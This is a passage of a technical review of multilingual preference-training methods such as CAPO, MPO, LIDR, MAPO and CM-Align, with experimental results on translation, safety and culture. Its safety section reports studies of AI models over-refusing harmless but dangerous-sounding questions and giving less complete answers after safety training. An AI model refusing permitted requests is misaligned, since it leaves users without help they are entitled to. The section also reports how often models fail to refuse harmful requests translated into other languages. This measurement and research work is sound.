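Which pairs to remove depends on how the data will be used. If the chosen answer's translation scores 70 out of 100 and the rejected one's scores 72, both translations are mediocre, but the ranking has probably survived because translation damaged the answers about equally. If the scores are 60 and 95, the rejected answer may now be the better one, so the pair should be removed. If the training loss includes a likelihood term, the chosen answer's translation also needs a good score.

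The filter is only as reliable as its scores. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of Pali-to-English translation, uses AI judges to label 3,000 items but checks them against 500 labels by the author, because AI judges can favour their own output or give different verdicts when the prompt changes. A similar check by native speakers would be sensible before filtering preference data in Bengali, where a judge may miss translationese.

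Li and colleagues used pre-trained language models to filter out unnatural translations and, separately, had language models polish translations. Both approaches led translation models trained on the data to produce more natural output, but the experiments don't show what either would do for preference pairs on topics such as sleep or tax.

Native speakers can correct translated pairs instead. If they edit both answers, the difference in content remains and much of the translationese disappears. If they edit only the chosen answer, the pair also teaches the model to prefer natural writing, but the model may learn the style and not the content. Editing both answers costs more, which removes some of the reason for using machine translation.

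Preference training can also target unnatural writing directly. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) describes training models with DPO on pairs created by artificially altering text, and reports tests in English, French and Chinese. The trained models' vocabulary and grammar became more natural by the paper's own measures.

### CAPO: weighting pairs by confidence

CAPO's training pairs, like its test pairs, rank a human correction above the raw machine translation. Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 of these pairs, 100 for each of eight target languages. Each prompt asks for a translation of an English sentence. Some corrections change very little, and in one of the paper's German examples the two answers are identical, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

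CAPO is meant to let training respond to how clear each preference is. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

with β = 0.1 and α = 2. Although Pokharel and colleagues describe the ratio as scaling the loss, the formula adds it to the usual difference. These invented numbers show how the ratio shrinks as the preference for the chosen answer becomes clearer, contrary to their intention:

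| Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | β × difference | α × ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −100 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.127 |
| −100 | −110 | 1.0 | 1.82 | 0.058 |
| −60 | −110 | 5.0 | 1.09 | 0.002 |

The loss still falls because the difference grows faster than the ratio term shrinks. But if the rejected answer's log-probability is above −20 (that is, −α/β), as it can be for short or very predictable answers, making the chosen answer more probable increases the loss.

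The ratio term also explains why CAPO's training loss starts so low, which Pokharel and colleagues present as an advantage. When both answers are equally probable, the loss is 0.127, compared with 0.693 without the ratio, even though the model has learned nothing yet.

CAPO beat DPO by 16% on reward accuracy, measured here as the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the corrected translation a higher probability than the raw one. It beat DPO with a likelihood term by 33% and came first in every language except English.

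This measure suits CAPO better than DPO, because CAPO directly trains the order of the two probabilities, whereas DPO trains their shifts from the reference model. In the "Turncoat" example, the untrained model favoured the wrong translation by 3.72. DPO reduced this margin to 0.26, which is a large improvement but still counts as a failure. After CAPO training, the model favoured the right translation by 5.75.

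The gains on general tasks were smaller. On multilingual MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scored answers out of 10, the average over seven languages was 7.03 before training, 7.09 with DPO and 7.40 with CAPO. The largest gain was in Chinese, from 6.55 to 7.62, while German fell from 7.43 to 7.07. On summaries, CAPO beat DPO in six of eight languages with GPT-4o as the judge. But with only 50 examples per language, a win rate of 56% could easily be due to chance.

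CAPO's results therefore support learning from human corrections more than they support its specific formula. None of the experiments varies the quality of the corrections or applies CAPO to translated answers to ordinary questions, so CAPO is untested as a remedy for the noisy pairs that machine translation produces.

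## Safety behaviour, local norms and the limits of an English standard

Even a perfect translation doesn't help if the English answer is wrong for the person asking, which happens more often in some subjects than in others. An English standard is easiest to justify for safety, because models should refuse to help someone build a bomb whatever language the request is in, and they refuse most reliably in English.

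### Safety training outside English

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests mainly with English examples, and this refusal behaviour carries over only partly to other languages. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on MultiJail, 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 14.6% of them in English, 52.4% in Korean and 49.5% in Bengali. Gemma-2-9B failed to refuse 2.5% in English and 20.3% in Bengali.

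Zhao and colleagues count irrelevant replies as failures, so not all of these failures are dangerous. Qwen2.5-7B failed on 98.1% of the Swahili requests, but it often writes Swahili unrelated to the question.

Larger models also protect users unevenly across languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with copies that had lost their safety behaviour. Safety training prevented fewer harmful answers in most other languages than in English, although Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B came close to equal protection. Adding other major languages to the training isn't enough, since *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety training on high-resource languages alone consistently did worse than training that also covered lower-resource languages.

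### How MPO matches the English margin

MPO (multilingual reward gap optimisation) uses the strength of the model's English refusals as the goal for other languages. In each preference pair, the chosen answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected answer complies. The margin between them, or reward gap, is the difference in average log-probability per token:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

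Llama-3.1-8B had an average margin of 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the refusal was about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the harmful answer (e^1.58 ≈ 4.9). In Swahili the margin was 0.05, which makes the two almost equally probable. Languages with wider margins generally had fewer failures. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = \big(\beta\,\text{RG}_t - \text{RG}_e\big)^2 + \lVert h_e - h_e^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

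Here RG*ₜ* is the current model's margin for a target-language pair, and RG*ₑ* is the frozen reference model's margin for the English version of the same pair. The second term protects the model's English by keeping *h*ₑ, its internal representation of the English text, close to the reference model's.

DPO always rewards a wider margin, whereas MPO trains towards a particular width. With β = 1 and an English margin of 1.6, the first term of the MPO loss is 2.40 for a Swahili margin of 0.05, zero for a margin of 1.6 and 0.16 for a margin of 2.0. Training therefore narrows a margin that exceeds the English one, although an appendix to the paper describes it as preserving or enlarging such a margin. For Gemma and Qwen, β was 1.5, which sets the target at two thirds of the English margin.

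However, the same margin per token adds up to a stronger preference over a longer answer. If two English answers have 20 tokens each and their Bengali translations have 80 each, a margin of 1.58 per token totals about 32 in English and 126 in Bengali. MPO therefore requires a much stronger preference in languages that tokenisers split into more pieces. Removing the division by length doesn't solve this, because it raised Llama's average failure rate to 45.1%, above the 31.9% before training.

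Zhao and colleagues took 100 harmful English requests and harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset. The model wrote its own English refusals, and Google Translate translated everything into six other languages, which gave 700 pairs. The table shows the average share (%) of MultiJail requests that each model failed to refuse in English and five other languages. GPT-4o translated the answers into English before judging them.

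| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 11.0 | 37.6 |
| SFT | 22.3 | 10.1 | 35.2 |
| DPO | 14.7 | 10.6 | 36.0 |
| Best of nine baselines | 11.5 | 8.8 | 33.2 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 6.8 | 30.3 |

MPO did best with all three models. Its lead over DPO was largest for Llama in Swahili, where DPO left the failure rate almost unchanged at 37.1% and MPO lowered it to 10.8%. Scores for conversation, general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same or rose slightly.

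The choice of loss affected the failure rate more than the source of the pairs did. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on pairs built with LIDR, using DPO plus a likelihood term, the failure rate rose sharply, to 80.0% in Bengali and 81.3% in Swahili. With the MPO loss on LIDR pairs, the rates were 8.9% and 11.1%. On pairs from MAPO, the average failure rate was 16.4% with DPO and 4.7% with MPO.

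### What the English margin contributes

To test whether the margin has to come from English, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with margins from other languages and with constants. The table lists their Llama results by the size of the target margin.

| Source of the target margin | Average size | Requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.04 | 58.2 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 44.5 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 56.9 |
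| Constant | 0.5 | 21.2 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 17.0 |
| Constant | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| English (MPO) | 1.58 | 6.0 |
| Constant | 1.58 | 5.1 |
| Constant | 2.0 | 2.1 |

They conclude that English gives a better signal than other languages and that matching each pair's margin separately works better than using one constant. But their results vary much more with the size of the margin than with its source. A constant of 1.58 did slightly better than the English margins on safety and almost as well on conversation, with an average mark of 5.17 out of 10 against 5.25. English seems to help mainly by giving a margin of a sensible size. A constant of 2.0 prevented more harmful answers but lowered the conversation mark to 4.47.

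The standard doesn't have to be English either. Qwen2.5's result in the first table uses Chinese, its other strong language, as the reference. With English as the reference, its average failure rate was 35.6%, slightly worse than with SFT.

### Whether over-caution carries over

A model can also refuse harmless questions, for example by treating "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" as a request for help with violence. LIDR could copy this fault into other languages. If the model refuses the question in English but gives sound gardening advice in Russian, LIDR marks the translated refusal as chosen and the advice as rejected.

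MPO can't directly copy a refusal of a harmless prompt, because all its training prompts are harmful. But this creates a different risk, since nothing in the target-language pairs shows the model when to stop refusing. After MPO training, Llama's failure rate on MultiJail was between 1.0% and 12.4% in the five other languages, below its original English rate of 14.6%, so the model had become more cautious than the standard it was supposed to match. On AdvBench-X, a second test, the rates for Bengali and Swahili remained above the original English rate. Zhao and colleagues tested general ability but not harmless questions that sound dangerous, so their results don't show whether MPO causes over-refusal.

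Yoon and colleagues measured how much safety training worsens answers to such questions. They took 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from each of three test sets and used GPT-4o to translate them from English into five languages. GPT-5-mini then compared each model's answers with those of a copy without safety behaviour. In most cases, the copy won more often in the other languages than in English. On two of the test sets, the models refused about equally often in most settings, so counting refusals would have missed the difference. The safety-trained answers lost mainly because they were less practical or less complete.

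They also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then added 20,000 ordinary examples for one and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. On the sensitive-sounding prompts, GPT-5-mini preferred the version without safety data in 57.9% of English comparisons, but in only 39.5% to 43.8% of those in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The over-caution stayed largely in English, much as the benefits of English safety training do. Over-caution copied from English is therefore unlikely to explain why some released models lose more helpfulness in other languages than in English. This result doesn't rule out over-refusal with MPO, which trains on refusals in the target language.

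Later work pays more attention to this problem. *Who Bridges Safety?* found no excessive rise in refusals of harmless requests after its own form of safety training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses MPO as a baseline, generates preference pairs whose chosen answers must be both helpful and safe. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a dataset in 12 European languages for studying whether refusals stay consistent and how multilingual training affects general ability.

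### Harms that depend on place

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes global harms, which people recognise everywhere, from local harms, which take cultural or historical knowledge to understand. A request for a suicide method is a global harm. The paper's examples of local harm include a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. A reader who doesn't know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out may take the prompt for an odd question about schools.

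Paid native speakers wrote roughly 900 prompts in each of eight languages, translated them into English and labelled each one global or local. They labelled 34% of the 7,419 prompts local, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Such a wide range probably reflects differences in how the annotators applied the labels as well as differences between the countries.

For training, Aakanksha and colleagues had Cohere's Command R+ write variations on 50 global and 50 local prompts per language. Two multilingual models answered the new prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. Native speakers therefore decided which prompts were harmful, but not which answers were better. The resulting pairs made up 15% of the training data, and the rest were general-purpose pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Aya model went through SFT and then DPO in six languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to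 the prompts written by native speakers. The first row is calculated from the published reductions.

| Safety examples in the training data | Global harms | Local harms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36 | 26 |
| Global only | 12.2 | 10.7 |
| Local only | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Both | 12.9 | 10.6 |

Training on global harms alone removed more than half of the harmful answers to local prompts, which supports the idea of a shared standard. But training on local examples worked best for both kinds of harm. Aakanksha and colleagues call this surprising and do not identify a cause. The three training sets gave much more similar results with SFT alone, so the advantage of local examples appeared mainly after DPO.

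The averages also hide a failure in French. Harmful answers fell by 32% overall, but those to local prompts became more common.

Native speakers who checked a sample judged 56.7% of the model's answers harmful before training and 30.5% after. GPT-4's figures were 30.8% and 14.4%. Both sets of ratings show a large improvement, but GPT-4 flagged only about half as many answers as the native speakers did. GPT-4 also labelled the training pairs, so a kind of local harm that it doesn't detect could survive training and go unnoticed in the test.

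### A right answer for the wrong country

Suppose a woman in Germany asks in German whether she can return shoes she bought online because she doesn't like them. The model correctly replies that under EU law she normally has 14 days to withdraw from the purchase without giving a reason. Asked the same question in English, it answers as if the customer were American and says that it depends on the shop's policy.

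LIDR marks the translated English answer as chosen. For example, the English answer might deserve 9 out of 10 from an American reader and the native German answer 8 from a German one. A flawless translation of the English answer would still deserve only 3, because its advice is wrong in Germany. In LIDR's inequality, the loss *t* would be 6, while the advantage of the English answer, *q*ₑ − *q*ₙ, would be only 1. The pair would be in the wrong order, and training on it would move the model towards telling German customers that they may have no right to a refund.

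MAPO also gives the wrong German answer the higher score, but for a different reason. An answer saying that returns depend on the shop makes the English anchor much more probable than the correct answer does. CM-Align's vote doesn't help if all 30 English answers are written for an American customer. CroCo doesn't use an English answer, but it can rank the German answers correctly only if its reward model has learned German consumer law.

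Questions that depend on an American setting are fairly common, judging by how many Liu and colleagues adapted for OMGEval. That count is only a rough guide to how often an English anchor would mislead, because a question about an American businessman can have the same correct answer everywhere.

English can be the weaker language for cultural questions. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked models about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture in English and in the culture's own language, and the models consistently answered better in the native language. The difference *q*ₑ − *q*ₙ is then negative on average, so even a lossless translation can't satisfy LIDR's inequality. The gap was narrower for everyday common sense. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because local people seldom write down what everyone around them knows, whereas foreigners ask about it and explain it.

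### What native preferences add

CARE contains 3,490 questions about cultural knowledge, opinions, social norms, everyday commonsense and language. Guo and colleagues selected many of them from existing datasets, where cultural questions were often rare. In one collection, only 457 of 14,210 Arabic examples qualified. Native speakers studying abroad added 646 questions on norms and commonsense, drawing on online discussions of culture shock.

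Native annotators then rated nine models' answers for cultural appropriateness on a scale of 1 to 10. A second group rated a sample of the answers and largely agreed with them. For each question, the highest-rated answer became the chosen one and the lowest-rated became the rejected one.

The table gives average scores out of 10 for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, calculated from the published results. Each culture has 150 test questions in its own language. GPT-4o scored the answers against a human reference, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers. The experiment used translations of two English preference datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca.

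| Training | Arab culture | Chinese culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 5.27 | 3.46 |
| DPO on translated UltraFeedback | 4.18 | 5.35 | – |
| DPO on translated OpenOrca | 3.99 | 5.11 | 3.25 |
| MAPO on CARE | 4.25 | 5.58 | 3.55 |
| DPO on native preferences | 4.29 | 5.75 | 3.68 |

Native preferences gave the best average for all three cultures, and translated OpenOrca pairs made the models worse on Chinese and Japanese culture. But MAPO, which ranks answers by agreement with English, achieved about 70% of the gain from native preferences. It did better than native preferences in three of the 12 combinations of model and culture, including Llama-3.1-8B on Arab and Japanese culture.

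This gain suggests that an English anchor can be useful on cultural questions. Many of these questions, such as who wrote a famous Chinese novel, have the same answer in every language, and the anchor can help with those. Guo and colleagues suggest that methods like MAPO can improve a model that already has the basic cultural knowledge. Some of the gain might also have come from clearer or fuller answers. Separate MAPO results for social norms and for facts would help distinguish these explanations.

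Preference training adds little when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Training on native preferences raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Japanese culture from 2.63 to 3.11. A version that was further pre-trained and instruction-trained in Japanese scored 5.69, and native preferences raised that to 6.01. Training on text in the language therefore seems to matter far more than training on ranked answers.

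Some of this knowledge is hard to find in text. Native speakers knew the answers to at least 87% of the questions about norms and commonsense in each culture. When Guo and colleagues searched Google for the same questions and scored the best of the first ten pages, the average scores were 3.0 out of 10 or lower.

### Restricting or supplementing the anchor

Zhao and colleagues defend the English standard for safety by calling safety guidelines universal principles, citing the user policies of OpenAI and Meta. But a company may apply the same rules to all its users whether or not they agree with them. The narrower claim that people everywhere reject certain harms is easier to defend, and Zhao and colleagues leave the wider question of cultural values to future work. Even when people agree that something is harmful, the best reply can depend on the country. For example, an English refusal might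 give a suicidal user an American helpline number, which would be no use to a user in India even if the refusal were translated into Hindi.

One reply to the objections is to use the English anchor only for mathematics, code and shared harms. Experiments with the anchor have found gains in all three areas, but none trained a single model on a mixture of questions with the anchor switched off for the local ones. That would require a reliable way to sort the questions. Aakanksha and colleagues relied on native speakers to separate local harms from global ones, and some local questions, such as one about returning shoes, don't look cultural.

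Soegeng and colleagues' method is more flexible because it chooses the reference language separately for each question, but it didn't improve answers in the local languages.

Another option is to keep the English-anchored pairs and add native preferences. CARE shows that native preferences help by themselves, but Guo and colleagues did not combine them with pairs from MAPO or LIDR. Their closest experiment mixed cultural subjects rather than preference standards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on equal numbers of pairs about users' local culture, foreign cultures, or both. Training on foreign cultures alone gave the lowest scores on the local culture, and the mixture did best. Aakanksha and colleagues came closer to combining the two standards by training on local prompts alongside general pairs derived from English data, but GPT-4, not native speakers, ranked the answers in both sets.

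The amount of native data required may be manageable. Guo and colleagues found that a quarter of CARE's Chinese pairs was enough to improve the answers of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and scores rose further as they added the rest.

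## How the methods compare with each other and with the alternatives

Native preferences are the best data for questions about local life, but few languages have them. A developer without them must use an English-anchored method or something simpler. Few papers test several of these methods on the same model, and the CM-Align paper covers the widest range of tasks.

### MAPO, LIDR and CM-Align on three models

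Zhang and colleagues trained three chat models for one round with each method, using prompts in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian. They tested mathematics on MGSM in ten languages, code on a multilingual version of HumanEval (short programming tasks) in seven, and open questions on OMGEval in seven. The table gives averages across all of each test's languages, including English. Mathematics is scored by accuracy, code by the share of programs that pass their tests, and open questions by the length-controlled win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, all in per cent.

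| Task | Model | Before training | Random pairs | MAPO | LIDR | CM-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | 58.8 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 57.0 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 57.9 | 56.8 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 61.2 |
| Code | Llama-3.2-3B | 29.4 | 29.1 | 37.8 | 16.1 | 47.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 38.9 | 32.3 | 49.1 | 42.4 | 53.3 |
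| Open questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6 | 32.6 | 39.5 | 20.5 | 42.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.2 | 28.3 | 32.9 | 21.4 | 40.4 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 44.1 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 42.7 | 55.3 |

CM-Align has the highest average in every row. Its lead over MAPO is clearest in code, at 4 to 11 points. In mathematics, the lead is 4.9 points for Llama-3.2-3B but only about one point for the other two models, and those smaller leads could be due to chance.

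MAPO also beats the untrained model in every row. Most of its larger gains here are in code and open questions, although She and colleagues designed it for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that translation probability is a useful measure of quality for such tasks, although they argue that it may be a poor one.

LIDR's average score is below the untrained model's in seven of the nine rows, and in those seven it is also below the score for random pairs. But on English open questions, LIDR had the best result with all three models, raising Qwen2.5-3B from 43.2% to 62.7%, compared with 46.4% for CM-Align.

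### Why LIDR gained in one paper and lost in another

The conflict with LIDR's own results is partly due to the use of different models. LIDR needs a model that can translate its own answers well, and a model with 3 billion parameters may not be able to. On open questions in Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian, Llama-3.2-3B's average win rate fell from 20.2% to 5.6%, while Llama-3-8B's rose slightly, from 33.4% to 34.3%. Qwen2.5-3B's win rate fell to about 3% or 4% in Spanish, French and Russian but rose from 22.2% to 52.2% in Chinese, one of its strongest languages.

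Zhang and colleagues blame the models' translation ability, and this pattern is consistent with that explanation. Answers in the wrong language could also produce win rates this low, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. Translating answers that contain code carries an extra risk, because the model may also alter the code.

The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are harder to explain, because Yang and colleagues reported large gains with the same model. The table compares the two sets of MGSM results (%), averaged over the same ten languages.

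| Source of the result | Before training | After one round of LIDR |
|---|---|---|
| LIDR paper | 41.7 | 53.8 |
| CM-Align paper | 57.9 | 54.5 |

The trained models score within a point of each other, but the two teams' scores for the untrained model differ by 16 points, so they must have prompted or marked it differently. Yang and colleagues told the model which language to answer in. If the CM-Align prompts left it free to reason in English, LIDR may have removed that advantage by teaching it to reason in the language of the question. This is a guess, but it would explain why scores also fell in languages outside the training data, such as German (from 60.8% to 47.6%) and Japanese (from 50.0% to 38.8%).

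The training data also differed. Yang and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved correctly in English. The CM-Align version of LIDR had no answer key, so some of its chosen answers were translations of wrong solutions.

On open questions, the loss for Llama-3-8B comes entirely from Bengali, which was not a training language. The model's win rate in Bengali fell from 59.5% to 37.2%. Without Bengali, LIDR would have raised the average by about two points, which agrees better with the LIDR paper.

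### LIDR, ICR and LaCoMSA on open questions

Tran and colleagues compare LaCoMSA with LIDR and ICR on X-AlpacaEval. Their main model is a research version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, already trained with SFT and DPO in English. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo after one round. The LIDR figures for the main model are from its better round.

| Method | Main model: English | Main model: four other languages | Main model: average | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: average |
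|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| LIDR | 18.7 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| ICR | 20.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20.1 |
| LaCoMSA | 26.0 | 17.1 | 18.8 | 21.2 |

LaCoMSA leads after one round, but ICR nearly catches up in the second. After two rounds on the main model, both average 17.5% across the four languages other than English. ICR is ahead in Russian (18.1% to 14.7%), LaCoMSA is ahead in Spanish and French, and they tie in German. LaCoMSA still leads the overall average, 19.1% to 18.2%, because it scores higher in English. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two methods are nearly level, at 22.1% and 22.0%.

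A developer could choose between ICR and LaCoMSA based on what is available. ICR needs copies of the model from before and after preference training in English, while LaCoMSA needs only the model and some ordinary sentences in each language. LaCoMSA also works with little data. It gained 4.6 points from 1,000 prompts per language, slightly more than ICR gained in its first round from 3,000.

LIDR's second-round gain on open questions seems to have come from longer answers. Without a length correction, its average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 20.9% to 22.2% in that round, but with the correction it fell from 17.6% to 16.8%.

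### How far to trust the rankings

In both papers, the team that ran the test had also developed the winning method, as was the case when LIDR beat MAPO in mathematics. This needn't involve unfairness, because a team knows its own method best and spends most of its time on it. Still, the test conditions can favour one method. Zhang and colleagues gave every method one round, whereas She and colleagues used three for MAPO's main results and Yang and colleagues used two for LIDR.

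Tran and colleagues took the main model's LIDR and ICR figures from the ICR paper, written by the researchers who created both methods. The people running LIDR and ICR therefore knew the methods well, but they ran them in a separate experiment from LaCoMSA.

None of these papers tests CM-Align against ICR or LaCoMSA. LIDR appears in both comparisons, but it can't serve as a common reference point. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it gained 3.9 points on X-AlpacaEval and lost 1.4 on OMGEval, which has different questions, partly different languages and a weaker opponent.

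CroCo's comparison is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues compare finished MAPO and ICR models, with 13 and 8 billion parameters, with EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Aya model. In Spanish, the ICR model scored 41.8, which is 10.0 points below untrained EuroLLM and 1.0 below untrained Aya, so the size of the gap depends on which unrelated model is the baseline. Zhang and colleagues write that ICR and MAPO degrade EuroLLM, but neither model started from EuroLLM. The comparison can only show which finished model scores higher, not which training method works better.

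Comparing gains across papers is also risky, because a method can gain a lot simply by starting from a low score. *Aligning LLMs for Multilingual Consistency in Enterprise Applications* (Agarwal, Meghwani and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 28.1% on MGSM for Llama-3-8B without further training. It appears to have used the instruct version, for which the other two papers report 41.7% and 57.9%.

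### SFT on translated answers

SFT on translated answers is the simplest alternative, since it needs only good English answers and a translation system, with no rejected answers. In the CM-Align experiments, GPT-4o translated 4,500 mathematics problems and their correct solutions into four languages. SFT on these translations raised the average MGSM score from 58.8% to 62.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 57.9% to 60.6% for Llama-3-8B, but lowered it from 57.0% to 55.7% for Qwen2.5-3B.

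On Llama-3-8B, SFT scored higher than CM-Align in the five training languages, 69.8% against 67.3%, but it had the advantage of an answer key, so all the solutions it trained on were correct. When CM-Align also used the answer key, it reached 69.1% in those languages. In the five untrained languages, CM-Align scored 55.1% without the answer key and 54.2% with it, compared with 51.4% for SFT.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen's loss to translationese. But translationese can only partly explain why SFT did little for this model, because SFT on Qwen's own correct solutions, which contain no translated text, raised its average by only 0.7 points.

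SFT lowered scores far more in the CroCo experiments. When Zhang and colleagues trained on answers in all seven languages together, the Aya model lost 3.8 to 11.3 points on EuroEval in every language, with the largest drop in Italian, and EuroLLM-9B lost 3.8 to 9.9 points. EuroLLM-9B also lost 5.2 to 8.2 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data, whereas CroCo raised these scores by up to half a point.

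Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training, and say that translation errors make it worse. But Aya also lost 2.8 points in English after training on the original English answers alone. The learning rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for DPO, which may account for some of the forgetting. The 11.3-point drop is therefore evidence about only one training recipe, and a lower learning rate might have reduced it.

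SFT on translations makes most sense when the answers are known to be correct, or when the model's main problem is answering in the wrong language, as in LIDR's tests. It is a poor choice for a model that already writes the target language well.

### Preference training in English alone

Training only on English preference pairs is the least expensive kind of preference training because those pairs are plentiful. It can also improve performance in other languages, as CroCo's English-only run did in Danish.

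The first row of the X-AlpacaEval table above already reflects English preference training, because the main model had gone through English DPO. In the ICR experiments by Yang and colleagues, English DPO raised the average win rate in the four other languages by about as much as one round of LaCoMSA added later.

After English DPO, a quarter of the answers to questions in those four languages were still in the wrong language. English pairs don't directly train a model to answer a Russian question in Russian. A sensible order would therefore be to train on English pairs first, then check which problems remain before building pairs in other languages.

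### Native answers and online reinforcement learning

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built preference data for 23 languages. For each translated prompt, one of Cohere's models answered directly in the target language. Another model answered in English, and that answer was machine-translated into the target language. A reward model then ranked the two answers. The aim was to steer training away from translation artefacts.

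This is compatible with LIDR, even though LIDR always prefers the translation. LIDR's native answers come from a small model that often switches to English, while the direct answers of Dang and colleagues come from a much larger model that Cohere built for multilingual use. A translation is the better example only when the model writing the native answer is weak. Using a reward model to choose between the two answers in each pair avoids having to assume which is better.

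Dang and colleagues used the data to train Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, and compared DPO with online reinforcement learning. Their online method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. If four answers get rewards of 8, 6, 5 and 5, the best one exceeds the average of the other three by about 2.7, so training makes the model more likely to write it.

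In experiments with Aya 23, online training did better than offline DPO, and the best model won 54.4% of comparisons with the original. Training on English data alone improved results in other languages, and adding more languages improved them further. In CroCo's Danish test, however, online DPO did no better than offline DPO. The two studies used different algorithms and reward models, so it is unclear when online training is worth the extra computation.

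The approach suits open-ended questions in many languages at once. It needs access to a strong multilingual model and to a reward model that works in all the languages, and the reward model has to run throughout training. Developers can't use it for languages that no existing system writes well.

### Training on the same question in several languages at once

Agarwal and colleagues at Oracle changed only how they grouped the training examples. A model usually learns from a random batch of examples at each step. In their method, batch-wise consistency training, each batch contains the same question in several languages, so every update has to suit all of those languages.

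The main task imitates a company's search assistant. The model receives a question and ten documents and must reply either that the answer is present or that it doesn't know. Human translators put 500 business documents into six languages, which gave 2,000 examples per language. Training used DPO or ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model.

The method raised accuracy outside English by up to 23.9%. It also did better than ORPO on the same examples in random order, which is good evidence that the grouping itself helps. Adding English to the batches again helped in the other languages, where the accuracy of Mixtral-8x22B, a very large open model, rose from 66.3% to 76.0%. Machine-translated examples also worked, though slightly less well than human translations.

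These experiments include models with 70 billion parameters or more, much larger than most in this field. Llama-3.1-70B's score on MGSM rose from 57.2% to 74.9%, but this compares it only with the same model before this training. Ordinary ORPO might have produced some of the same gain.

The results in four new languages, including Thai and Hungarian, need similar caution. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 33.7% to 37.8% on the search task, but always giving the same one of the two required replies would score 50%. Many answers probably matched neither reply, so part of the improvement may come from following the format better.

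When a task has only two possible replies, the one that isn't preferred is also automatically the rejected answer. For an open-ended question, such as one about insomnia, somebody would still have to find a worse answer in each language. Batch-wise training could therefore be added to the other methods more easily than it could replace them. CM-Align's pairs, for example, already come from the same prompts in five languages. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare batch-wise training with MAPO or LIDR.

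### Rewarding a correct answer in the right language

Mathematics and code allow a more direct method than using an English anchor, because a program can check each answer. The model is rewarded for being correct and also for using the right language. Suppose a correct number earns 1 point and the share of the solution written in Thai earns up to 0.5. A correct solution entirely in Thai then gets 1.5, a correct one in English 1.0 and a wrong one entirely in Thai 0.5. The weight of the language reward matters because if it could reach 2 points, a wrong solution in Thai could score higher than a correct one in English.

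DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a reward of this kind, the proportion of words in the target language, to stop its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from mixing languages while it worked through a problem. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Performance may drop more when a model that reasons best in English has to reason in a language it knows less well.

This method needs an answer key or a set of tests, but it avoids copying English mistakes. Elhady and colleagues showed that a vote among English answers can replace the key. Their method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MGSM score by almost 17 points, more than any mathematics gain in the CM-Align table. The models and test conditions differed, so this doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is better than DPO on pairs built by vote.

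A newer approach, *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), has a model teach itself. One copy of the model receives extra information, then guides a weaker copy as that copy writes its own answers. Zhang and colleagues say the method is meant to improve reasoning in low-resource languages.

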